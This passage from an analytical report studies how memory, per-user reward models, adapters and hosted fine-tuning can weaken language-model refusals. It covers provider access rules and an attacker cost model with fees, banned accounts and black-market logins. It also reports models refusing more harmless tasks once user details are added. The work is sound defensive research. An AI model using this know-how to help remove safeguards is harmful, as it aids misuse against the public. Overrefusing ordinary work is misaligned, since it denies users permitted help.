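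A simple remedy undid much of the damage done by memory without any retraining. Before answering, the system checked whether any retrieved memory might make the request look legitimate and, if so, added a reminder not to use personal information as a justification. On GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful compliance from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS and from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, both below the model's 23.1% rate without memory. With A-Mem, the rate fell only to 24.1%, and the system became noticeably worse at using memories in ordinary conversation.

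PS-Bench is good evidence that truthful, harmless memories can weaken refusals, but a poor basis for estimating how much they do so in ChatGPT or Gemini today. Its chat histories are partly synthetic, each harmful question appears on its own rather than within a conversation, and the memory systems are not the ones that OpenAI and Google run. GPT-4o is also well behind the models those companies now offer.

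### When personal context makes a model more careful

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that information about the user made models safer. They built a benchmark called PENGUIN, with 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, each presented with and without the user's background. Across six leading models, adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2%.

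Unlike PS-Bench, PENGUIN measures whether an answer is safe for a particular person. Luo and colleagues give the example of medication dosage guidance, which can be appropriate for one user and dangerous for another. Knowing about a user's health can help a model give better advice, but it has little bearing on whether the model would refuse to help someone commit a crime. The two results are compatible because the same background can help a model protect a vulnerable user and can also make a request it should refuse seem legitimate.

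*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closer to testing refusals. It uses 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Each model received harmful tasks and harmless counterparts under three conditions: no information about the user, a short biography of someone who works as a project coordinator and likes films, and the same biography plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

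Adding a user biography usually raised refusals on harmful tasks, and adding a disclosure of a mental health condition usually raised them further. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of these tasks with no biography, 56.8% with the biography and 61.9% with the disclosure as well. GPT 5.2 refused 48.9%, 52.8% and 59.1%. Refusals also rose on harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of those with no biography and 46.0% with the disclosure. In a small follow-up, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

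Yildirim describes the effects as modest and notes that some were no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They were also fragile, since DeepSeek 3.2 refused none of the harmful tasks in any condition when he added a simple adversarial prompt.

One plausible reason that context increased refusals in this study but reduced them in PS-Bench is relevance. The biography was unrelated to the tasks, so it provided no innocent explanation for them, whereas PS-Bench's memory systems searched for memories related to the question. The single-theme experiment is consistent with this, since harmful compliance rose mainly where the theme matched the question. But the studies also used different models and kinds of task, and no experiment has separated these factors.

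The two effects don't matter equally to an attacker, because she decides what to tell the assistant. She can leave out details that would make it more cautious, or turn personalization off. The added caution mostly affects users who have been open about themselves, so it is a weak safeguard even where it occurs.

### How strong a preference it takes to outweigh a refusal

Memory works through the model's interpretation of a prompt, which is hard to predict. Steering with a personal reward model follows a formula, so it is possible to calculate how far it can move a refusal. In the standard formula, which also underlies DPO, the system multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

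$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, $r_u(x,y)$ is the score the reward model predicts for user $u$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the system keeps to the original model. The number $Z_u(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose for simplicity that the model has only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful one, and that the reward model scores the harmful one higher by $\Delta$. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z_u$:

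$$\frac{\pi_u(\text{refuse})}{\pi_u(\text{comply})}=\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{comply})}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If the original odds are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing, they become even when $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ equals 99, so $\Delta/\beta$ is about 4.6. The table shows other values and includes a model that refuses more firmly.

| $\Delta/\beta$ | Starting from 99 to 1 | Starting from 9,999 to 1 |
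|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for refusing | 9,999 to 1 for refusing |
| 2.3 | about 10 to 1 for refusing | about 1,000 to 1 for refusing |
| 4.6 | even | about 100 to 1 for refusing |
| 9.2 | about 100 to 1 for complying | even |

Making the model about a hundred times less likely to comply only doubles the reward gap needed for even odds of compliance. Strong refusals help, but a large enough reward gap always overcomes them, because the formula doesn't limit how far reward can shift the odds.

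Whether 4.6 is a lot depends on $\beta$. A gap of $\Delta$ between two reward scores usually corresponds to a predicted probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$ that the user would prefer the higher-scoring answer, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. With $\beta$ at 1, the gap must be 4.6, so the reward model must predict a 99% chance that this user would prefer the harmful answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.46 is enough, which corresponds to a 61% chance. A provider that lowers $\beta$ to make personalization more noticeable therefore also makes refusals much easier to outweigh.

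The provider can also set its own limit by keeping every personal score between −1 and 1. $\Delta$ is then at most 2, and with $\beta$ at 1 the odds of refusing can fall by a factor of at most 7.4, such as from 99 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The provider can also keep its safety limits separate from the user's preferences, so that no preference can override them.

A system that chooses among finished answers can return a harmful one only if the model has produced one. Suppose the ranker described earlier, which picks one of 64 candidates, always prefers a harmful answer when there is one. If the model complies 1% of the time and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of the 64 is harmful is $1-0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. If the model complies once in 10,000 times, the chance is about 0.6%. Firmer refusals therefore help much more against this kind of ranker than against the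 formula with an unlimited reward.

### How much a few ratings can teach a reward model

These calculations take the reward gap as given. To produce it, the user's ratings have to teach the reward model that she prefers compliance, and many designs learn little from one person. *One Adapts to Any* represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

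The functions $\phi_k$ are learned from many people's data. Only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are personal, and in the main experiments each user had just two. The method uses meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can be adapted to a new user with a few comparisons. In the reported setup, this adaptation took a single training step per user.

On PRISM, a dataset of 1,287 people with about six conversations each, this reward model correctly predicted which answer a person preferred 65.3% of the time, less than one percentage point better than a model with no personalization (64.4%). It still beat the competing methods, several of which did no better than the unpersonalized model.

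That small gain suggests that a reward model of this kind would be a weak tool for removing refusals, but it isn't conclusive, because ordinary preferences are inconsistent and hard to learn, while a person who always marks refusals down gives a much clearer signal. The formula's structure may offer better protection. If none of the shared functions distinguishes a refusal from a harmful answer, no choice of weights can favour one over the other. If one of them does, how far the score can move depends on the range of weights a user can reach.

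Other designs aim for much more flexibility. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that reads between one and 64 example preferences along with the answer it is scoring, and adapts to them with no further training. On a general benchmark, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. As the researchers reversed more of the examples, the share of new decisions that followed the reversed preference rose roughly in step with the share of examples reversed.

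The reward model showed the same flexibility on safety, following reversed labels with up to 89% accuracy when its examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. In another test, Hong and colleagues combined examples that favoured helping and examples that favoured refusing. As the share of examples that favoured helping grew, the reward model became better at recognising when to respond and worse at recognising when to refuse. This trade-off was less severe for one of the model's two versions, which could do well on both.

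These experiments tested a reward model on its own rather than a finished assistant. To change what a user sees, its scores would have to outweigh the language model's own probability of refusing. The experiments do show that such a reward model has no fixed standard of safety. Two conventional reward models did not improve with the same examples by default, so a provider can choose how much of this flexibility to accept.

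### Do eight numbers leave refusals safer than four million?

A per-user adapter learns from a history of input–output pairs, such as films and the tags a user gave them. It can start with very little history. LINEUP, a system from Sui and colleagues that fits only eight parameters to each person, reached 80.6% accuracy on one classification task with a single record of the user's past behaviour, compared with 82.2% with the full history.

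Adapters vary widely in size. A rank-8 LoRA on one $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix has $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$ trainable numbers. The private LoRA that Sui and colleagues used for comparison has 4.19 million for each user, about 64 times as many. LINEUP's eight numbers take up 16 bytes.

Training only eight numbers could still do a lot of harm, because the count limits how many separate adjustments are possible but not how much each one can change. Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing a single refusal direction was enough to stop most refusals. An adapter with one trainable number could therefore remove them if that number controlled this direction. Even millions of trainable numbers could leave refusals intact if none of their possible settings affected refusal. Fewer numbers make a model safer only if no setting the user can reach lowers refusal.

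LINEUP's design shows how a provider might check this. In simplified form, its eight-number code $c_u$ changes the model's internal state $h$ at a given layer as follows:

$$h' = h + V c_u$$

The eight columns of the matrix $V$ are the directions in which a user's code $c_u$ can push the state. If $d$ is the direction that controls refusal, the code shifts the state along $d$ by $d^{\top}Vc_u$. This shift is zero for every possible code only when all eight columns are perpendicular to $d$. Because all users share $V$, a provider could check it once, whereas it would have to check four million private numbers separately for each person.

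Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions learned from one group's private adapters captured 54 to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, while 32 random directions captured less than 1%. Personal adaptation evidently keeps using the same small part of the model's internal space. That part may include directions that refusals depend on, since ordinary fine-tuning can disturb refusals, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

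The user also influences LINEUP through its bank of 32 shared corrections. The user's history and current question together select four of them, which allows 35,960 combinations before weighting. Together, the four can form a correction of rank 16 at each matrix they adapt, twice the rank of the LoRA in the example above. On a film-tagging task, accuracy was 47.0% without personalization, 63.4% with the shared bank and 64.5% once the eight-number code was added. Nearly all the gain from personalization therefore came from the selection, which is not part of the eight numbers. To judge such a system, a provider would have to test both the code and the corrections that a history can select.

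Checking the directions associated with safety is unlikely to be enough by itself, so a provider would still have to test the adapted model with harmful questions and count the refusals. SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, steers training away from those directions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the training data was explicitly harmful, models trained with ordinary LoRA answered 94 to 96% of harmful requests, and models trained with SaLoRA still answered 84 to 88%. Refusals evidently depended on more than the directions SaLoRA protected.

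Some researchers build small modules to change refusals on purpose. *Palette* (2026) aims to let authorized users get answers in one restricted domain while the model keeps refusing other harmful requests, and *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters that apply chosen parts of a safety policy. A hospital or a security firm could have good reasons to want such modules. These projects treat refusal as something a small module can adjust, so a provider shouldn't assume that a small personal adapter will leave refusals unchanged.

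### What is missing on per-user adapters

None of the studies cited so far trains an adapter on one person's history and then measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a user's data may gradually weaken safety, but they cite the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, which used ordinary fine-tuning, so the risk is inferred from other uses of the same method.

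It is reasonable to infer that personalizing a model on harmful data can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* reports that after LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave harmful answers more than 70% of the time on three sets of test questions. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost its refusals in the same way. Storing the adapter under one user's name would not prevent this.

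Fine-tuning on harmless data can either strengthen or weaken refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ordinary LoRA training on harmless examples raised the refusal rate of a small Llama model from 82% to 95%. *CSULoRA* (2026) found that safety losses from harmless training varied with the dataset and the settings. In the Alpaca experiments described earlier, training a LoRA on 5,000 ordinary examples weakened refusals, but training on 100 did not.

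A personal adapter would resemble one or another of these cases depending on whose words it learns to produce. If the provider trains it on the assistant's past answers, a history full of refusals should strengthen its tendency to refuse. If the provider trains it on text the user wrote or corrected, the user has much more control over what it learns. Research on adapters mostly uses records of what people did or wrote, because the aim is to imitate their choices and style.

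The length of the history may matter too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, add a penalty that holds a user's adapter close to a shared starting point. Its strength is

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\alpha\tilde H\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of examples from the user, $\tilde H$ measures how uncertain the model is about them, and $\alpha$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. At the same level of uncertainty, the penalty is a hundred times weaker with 500 examples than with five. This makes sense for personalization, because a handful of examples may be misleading and a long record is more reliable. For refusals it means that the protection fades as the history grows, and the Alpaca results suggest that longer training on harmless data is also when a LoRA begins to do damage. A regular user of a chat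 assistant could accumulate 5,000 exchanges in a few years. Before offering such adapters, a provider could train them on histories of increasing length and put the same harmful questions to each one.

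## Accounts, identity and who still has access

Anyone with a login to ChatGPT or Gemini can use its memory features, but fewer and fewer customers can fine-tune a closed model. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not accept new fine-tuning customers, and Microsoft limits most fine-tuning of closed models to existing or approved customers. Google still accepts ordinary cloud customers. An attacker's options therefore depend partly on the accounts she already has.

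### OpenAI's closing timetable

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. An organization is the account that holds a customer's API keys and billing, and it can belong to a single person. On July 2, OpenAI also excluded organizations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

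Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base model. OpenAI set the shutdown for October 23, 2026 for GPT-4.1 nano and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A model that a customer trains on the last permitted day will run for about a week. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, which also had an October 23 shutdown date, so only SFT and DPO are left. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same date, so nobody can now repeat the ten-example experiment of 2023 on its original hosted model.

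To use this service today, an attacker would need access through an organization that fine-tuned a model before May 7 and was still using one in the summer. The attacker could be a long-standing customer whose aims have changed, or an employee of an eligible company, since the rule applies to organizations rather than individuals. An outsider who opens an account this month cannot start a fine-tuning job.

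OpenAI's public notice does not describe the closure as a safety measure. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning. The notice covers only "self-serve" fine-tuning, so OpenAI may still train models privately for selected customers.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and is letting customers fine-tune the older ones for longer. By June 2026, Microsoft had scheduled the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini base models to retire in the first half of October. New customers can't fine-tune a model once its base model retires. Existing customers can keep training until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could therefore keep running on Microsoft's platform for nine months after OpenAI has shut down its own.

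These dates may move again. In February, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that customers had until March 31 to qualify for continued training of GPT-4o, which would last until at least the end of September. The post also described Microsoft as the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. By June, Microsoft had moved the end of training to April 2027 at the earliest.

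Microsoft decides who can fine-tune newer models. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 left preview in May 2026, but customers still need Microsoft's approval (Microsoft, 2026). Access to Microsoft's own recent models is narrower. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview in June that customers could join only through the company's Forward Deployed Engineers, who work directly with them. Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* names AT&T, Alaska Airlines and Woven by Toyota as users of tuned models, and directs anyone interested in licensed weights to a Microsoft account team. An attacker would have to pass as a large company with a business problem that Microsoft's staff wanted to work on.

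Google has kept fine-tuning more open. Google Cloud offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of Gemini models on a platform formerly called Vertex AI. Its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as a supported model. In September 2026, Google Cloud began letting customers create and monitor reinforcement tuning jobs in its web console as a preview feature, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

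Supervised tuning seems to be available for older Gemini models. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asks for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and reports that only the 2.5 models appear as options. This is one customer's report, and Google may have changed the options since. The tuning method matters because reinforcement tuning may be less effective than supervised tuning or DPO at weakening a firm refusal.

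The evidence on Anthropic is a year old. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared how eight AI companies protect their models from modification. It recorded one Claude model, the "older and smaller" Claude 3 Haiku, as open to supervised fine-tuning. Amazon offered that model through its Bedrock cloud service with safety mitigations in place. Microsoft sells access to several newer Claude models but does not list any of them as available for fine-tuning.

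| Provider | Closed models | Who can start a job in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Organizations that fine-tuned before May 7 and met the activity rule, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement only | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft | Its own MAI models | Companies working directly with Microsoft |
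| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash by reinforcement; 2.5 models by SFT, according to one customer | Cloud customers, with some models limited to approved projects |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock customers, as of November 2025 |

Closing these services protects less than it might seem to, because an attacker shut out of hosted fine-tuning might turn to an open model instead of a personalization feature. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute also found that seven of the eight companies, all except Anthropic, had released the weights of at least one model, and it found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the releases. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released their frontier models. Microsoft's Foundry will fine-tune some open models for customers, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Providers can still protect the models they haven't released, but whether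 that matters depends on how much better those models are than the open ones.

### What a customer has to show

A fine-tuning provider can learn about a customer from her billing account, her history with the service or an application that someone reviews. The least restricted services require only a billing account. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists an Azure subscription (a billing account for Microsoft's cloud), a Foundry project and the right role within it. Since May 2026, a customer can open a pay-as-you-go subscription inside Foundry, without going to a separate billing site. The list doesn't include an identity document or a statement of purpose, although a cloud company may make its own checks when someone opens a billing account.

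In Foundry, an ordinary user can train a model, but only an owner can deploy it, which means making it available to answer requests. This role requirement lets a company stop an employee from putting an untested model into use. It does little to protect Microsoft from a customer who opened the subscription herself, since she would normally control the roles in it.

Google apparently asks for about as much. The customer who wanted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described a project with an active billing account. In *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models*, another thread on a Google forum, a solo developer mentions fine-tuning models through a personal Gmail account and worries about losing access now that the platform has "enterprise" in its name. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's rules, but these suggest that an individual could use Google's fine-tuning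 service without representing a company.

A provider that reviews applications can consider what a billing account doesn't show, such as the customer's line of work and plans for the model. In October 2025, Microsoft already required customers to register for GPT-5 and granted access according to its own eligibility criteria. GPT-5 fine-tuning now needs approval as well. A review would probably stop a casual attacker, but it gives less protection against someone who applies through a genuine business or whose plans change after approval.

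OpenAI's cutoff dates work differently from both. They don't test whether a customer is honest, and an attacker who fine-tuned a model in April 2026 could still qualify. But they are useful to defenders because an attacker without the required history can't acquire it now, whatever she pays or claims.

Personalization has the fewest access requirements. A signed-in user of ChatGPT or Gemini can save an instruction without setting up a cloud project, applying for access or giving a reason. The process is meant to be easy because these features are for everyday preferences, such as having the assistant remember that a user is vegetarian, and it would be impractical for a provider to require a business case from every user.

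Stronger identity checks on consumer accounts would mainly help a provider recognise someone it had already banned, and would reveal little about a new user's intentions. Age checks would help even less, because they are meant to protect minors and an adult attacker could pass one honestly.

Some people with a good reason for wanting fewer refusals can ask for them openly. OpenAI runs a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted version of its services and meet its criteria. Customers must identify themselves before such a programme loosens the safeguards, but fine-tuning and personalization can both loosen them without that identification. A well-run programme also leaves fewer honest users looking for ways around refusals, which makes the remaining attempts easier to interpret.

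### What a ban reaches

A customer who loses her account can no longer send requests. She also loses any model she fine-tuned through the API, because its weights never left the provider's servers, and any stored memories or history that personalized the answers she received.

What a banned customer can rebuild depends on the provider and the kind of personalization. She presumably still has her training file, but she can no longer use it at OpenAI, because a replacement organization would be new to fine-tuning and therefore ineligible. OpenAI's timetable for closing fine-tuning has made a ban on a fine-tuning customer close to final, though OpenAI doesn't describe that as its purpose. At a provider that accepts new customers, a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can recognise her when she returns and whether a replacement account costs more than she is willing to pay.

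A user who loses a chat assistant account can retype a few saved sentences into a new one in a minute. A long history is much harder to replace, and if providers ever offer per-user adapters, one trained on years of conversation would take about as long to reproduce. Closing an account is therefore a weak penalty with the kind of personalization that exists now, but it could become a stronger one.

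When a provider closes an account, it should also disable any copies of the account's tuned models. Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a tuned model between subscriptions, so a provider in its position needs to trace where those copies have gone.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company handles organizations that send dangerous requests to GPT-5 and later models. If an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 models, which can be fine-tuned, predate this procedure, and OpenAI does not describe the same steps for them.

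Banning an organization for one user's violation can cut off thousands of other people who use its app, so OpenAI invites developers to send a safety identifier with each request. This is a stable code for one end user, which the developer makes by hashing an email address or internal user number. Hashing is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. When OpenAI suspects a user of a violation, it may hold back that user's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails.

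Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API, the app remembers each student, and one of its 10,000 users starts asking dangerous chemistry questions. If the company sends a user identifier with each request, OpenAI can block that user and leave the others alone. Without identifiers, OpenAI can see only that the requests come from the company, so it must either tolerate the questions or move towards cutting off everyone. Identifiers are optional, so the company decides whether OpenAI can block individual users. It has some reason to include them, because the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations.

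A block also applies to an identifier rather than a person, so OpenAI tells developers to make sure that blocked users cannot simply open a new account. This leaves the hardest part of enforcement to companies that may know little more about their users than an email address. Developers must also always send the same identifier for a user, because identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI APIs or sessions. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a student wrongly blocked over a chemistry assignment cannot get OpenAI to reverse the decision.

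OpenAI's stated grounds for restricting an individual identifier are currently limited to risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity, though it says its criteria may change. Someone who uses a personalized app to write fraudulent messages would not clearly meet those criteria, although OpenAI could still penalize the organization's account.

### Old models on one route, current models on the other

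Fine-tuning APIs mostly offer older models. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, but customers could fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Anthropic's leading model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune. Google was the exception because customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute listed as the company's leading model.

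Since February 13, 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to fine-tune only models that ChatGPT no longer offers, while ChatGPT's memory has worked with newer models that customers can't fine-tune on their own. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini would leave ChatGPT that day but remain available through the API. By then, only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o.

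Equal losses of refusals on the two routes can therefore carry different risks. Since fine-tuning seems to add no harmful skills, what the attacker gets depends on what the model already knew. If $c$ is the harmful-compliance rate and $q$ is the share of those answers that are good enough to use, then the chance that one request gives her something useful is

$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = c \times q$$

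A small loss of refusals in a strong model can matter more than a nearly total loss in a weak one. Suppose, hypothetically, that fine-tuning raises an old model's compliance with requests for help on a technical task to 90%, but only 5% of its answers would work. A user would succeed 4.5% of the time. If a current assistant complied with just 10% of such requests, but 60% of its answers would work, the user would succeed 6% of the time.

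For easier tasks the order reverses. An old model can write an abusive message or a plausible scam email almost as well as a new one, so $q$ is high for both and success depends mainly on compliance. With $q$ at 95% for both models, the fine-tuned one would succeed about 86% of the time and the assistant less than 10%. Someone who wants a large volume of simple harmful text would therefore do better with an old model that never refuses, while someone who needs expert help would prefer a current model, even one that refuses most of the time.

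Many tests of refusals report only $c$, or use a judge that checks whether an answer is detailed but not whether it would work. Comparing published rates across the two routes would therefore overstate the danger of fine-tuning an old model for difficult tasks. A provider that wants a fair comparison should have experts grade a sample of the harmful answers from each route.

The gap in age is much smaller at Google. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the company released that tunable model on May 19, 2026, more than a year after GPT-4.1. Google now also sells the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. At Microsoft, approved customers can tune the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI will withdraw from its own API on December 11, 2026. An attacker who could get through Google's or Microsoft's checks would therefore give up less capability than she would by tuning GPT-4.1 at OpenAI.

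## What each route costs an attacker

An attacker may have to pay the provider a fee and spend time working and waiting. She also risks the provider blocking the attempt or closing her account. Only the fee appears on a price list, and it is usually the smallest of these burdens.

### Training costs a dollar or two

OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Each pass over the file counts again. Suppose the attacker uploads ten examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts, with 500 tokens in each, and trains GPT-4.1 for ten passes:

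$$10 \times 500 \times 10 = 50{,}000\ \text{tokens}, \qquad 50{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$1.25$$

The same job on GPT-4.1 mini costs 25 cents. Output from the tuned GPT-4.1 costs $12 per million tokens, so a 1,000-token answer costs just over a cent.

The training method makes little difference to the fee. When Microsoft introduced DPO for GPT-4o, it charged the same as for supervised fine-tuning (Muralidharan, 2024, *Announcing Public Preview of Direct Preference Optimization Capabilities with Azure OpenAI Service*). Ten preference pairs, the number Yoon and colleagues used, would cost slightly more than ten ordinary examples because each pair contains two answers.

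Preparing the data can cost far more than training on it. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) breaks down the cost of an early experiment that used OpenAI's service to remove refusals. The dataset cost about $180, mostly for writing the prompts, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.10. The estimate for training GPT-4 was $63.18, assuming a price of $240 per million tokens. At GPT-4.1's current price, the same amount of training would cost about $6.60.

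Waiting adds little at the moment, since several jobs this small could fit into a day unless the provider held each one for review.

### What blocked attempts add

Let $F$ be the fee, $L$ the labour for each attempt and $A$ the cost of replacing a closed account. Let $q$ be the probability that the provider blocks an attempt (in the previous section, $q$ meant the share of usable answers). Assume for now that every block also costs the attacker her account. If attempts are independent, she needs $1/(1-q)$ of them on average for one success, and $q/(1-q)$ of them end in a block. The expected cost of one success is

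$$C=\frac{F+L}{1-q}+\frac{A\,q}{1-q}$$

If each attempt costs $1.25 in fees and $20 in labour, a replacement account costs $50, and the provider blocks 80% of attempts, an attacker will on average make five attempts and lose four accounts to succeed once. The attempts cost $106.25 and the accounts $200, for a total of about $306. All of these inputs except the fee are illustrative.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

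| Change to the example | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|
| None | $306.25 |
| Fee doubles to $2.50 | $312.50 |
| Labour doubles to $40 | $406.25 |
| Account cost doubles to $100 | $506.25 |
| Provider blocks 90% of attempts | $662.50 |
| Provider blocks only 50% | $92.50 |

Raising the fee is easy but would do little to deter an attacker. Doubling it would add $6.25 to the attacker's expected cost and double every honest customer's training bill. A minimum charge would do little more. Together AI, which fine-tunes open models for customers, lists a minimum of $4 per job in its *Pricing*. That minimum would add less than $14 to the attacker's expected cost in the example.

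Making accounts harder to open is better targeted, because an honest customer signs up once, while this attacker has to sign up again after each of her four bans. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway identities less convenient.

The $50 in the example may be too high for a service that asks only for a phone number. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports that verification for a fake social media account can cost as little as 8 cents. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers track these prices, attributes higher ones in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. AI accounts are also sold on the black market. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes discounts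 of up to 97% and sellers who replace banned logins free of charge. This comparison excludes stolen accounts, but they show that a ban can cost some attackers nothing. Setting $A$ to zero lowers the cost in the example to about $106.

Blocking more attempts has the largest effect in the table. Raising the block rate from 80% to 90% halves the share of attempts that get through and more than doubles the attacker's cost. But a stricter test will also stop more customers whose models are harmless.

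Providers have less control over the labour an attack requires, but they can make an attacker repeat it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered ways around them. An attacker who relied on one would have to find another. A provider could also add a waiting period. A one-day review would delay an honest customer by one day and this attacker by five days.

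The formula leaves out learning by the attacker and the provider. An attacker who learns from a failed attempt faces a lower $q$ on the next one. She also has less work to do, because she can reuse much of her file. A provider that watches a customer more closely after a failure raises $q$.

It also assumes that she can replace a closed account, which she can no longer do at OpenAI. There it makes more sense to ask how likely she is to succeed before she loses the account. If a block closes the account with probability $b$, that chance is

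$$\frac{1-q}{1-q+qb}$$

If the provider blocks each attempt with probability $q = 0.8$, an attacker succeeds 20% of the time when every block closes the account, and 50% of the time when one block in four closes it. If blocks never close the account, she can keep trying until she succeeds. A provider that tests models carefully but never acts against repeated failures therefore loses much of the benefit of its tests.

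### The same terms applied to personalization

Memory adds no separate fee to a chat account. This route mainly takes time, which the attacker spends writing instructions and asking questions. If an attempt fails, she gets a refusal instead of a blocked fine-tuning job, and she is unlikely to lose her account over one refusal.

Suppose an attacker's time is worth $20 an hour and each question takes a minute and a half, so each question costs 50 cents. In the PS-Bench tests, GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of harmful questions without memory and 29.3% with the memory system that weakened its refusals most. If the attacker never loses an account, a harmful answer costs $0.50/0.145, or about $3.45, without memory and about $1.71 with it. The memories in those tests came from users who meant no harm, so an attacker who chose them deliberately might lower the cost further.

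These are averages over many different questions, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an attacker asks one question repeatedly. If the model refuses that question every time, more attempts won't help. Personalization may therefore be useless to an attacker who needs a specific answer, even if it takes very little effort for one who will accept any of a range of harmful answers.

With fine-tuning, most of the cost comes before the first answer. If the tuned model complies with 90% of harmful questions, each answer costs about 57 cents, nearly all of it for the attacker's time. On these figures, she would need about 270 harmful answers before the lower cost per answer offset the initial $306. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by plotting the time an attacker spends getting around them against the number of harmful requests she gets fulfilled. On such a plot, the curve for fine-tuning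 would start high and stay almost flat, while the curve for memory would start low and keep rising.

The attacker also gets much clearer feedback from a fine-tuning job than from a personalization pipeline. The provider tells her whether the job finished, and some services also report training metrics. Together AI gives DPO customers the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly and a measure of how far it has moved from the original. These figures show that training had an effect, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

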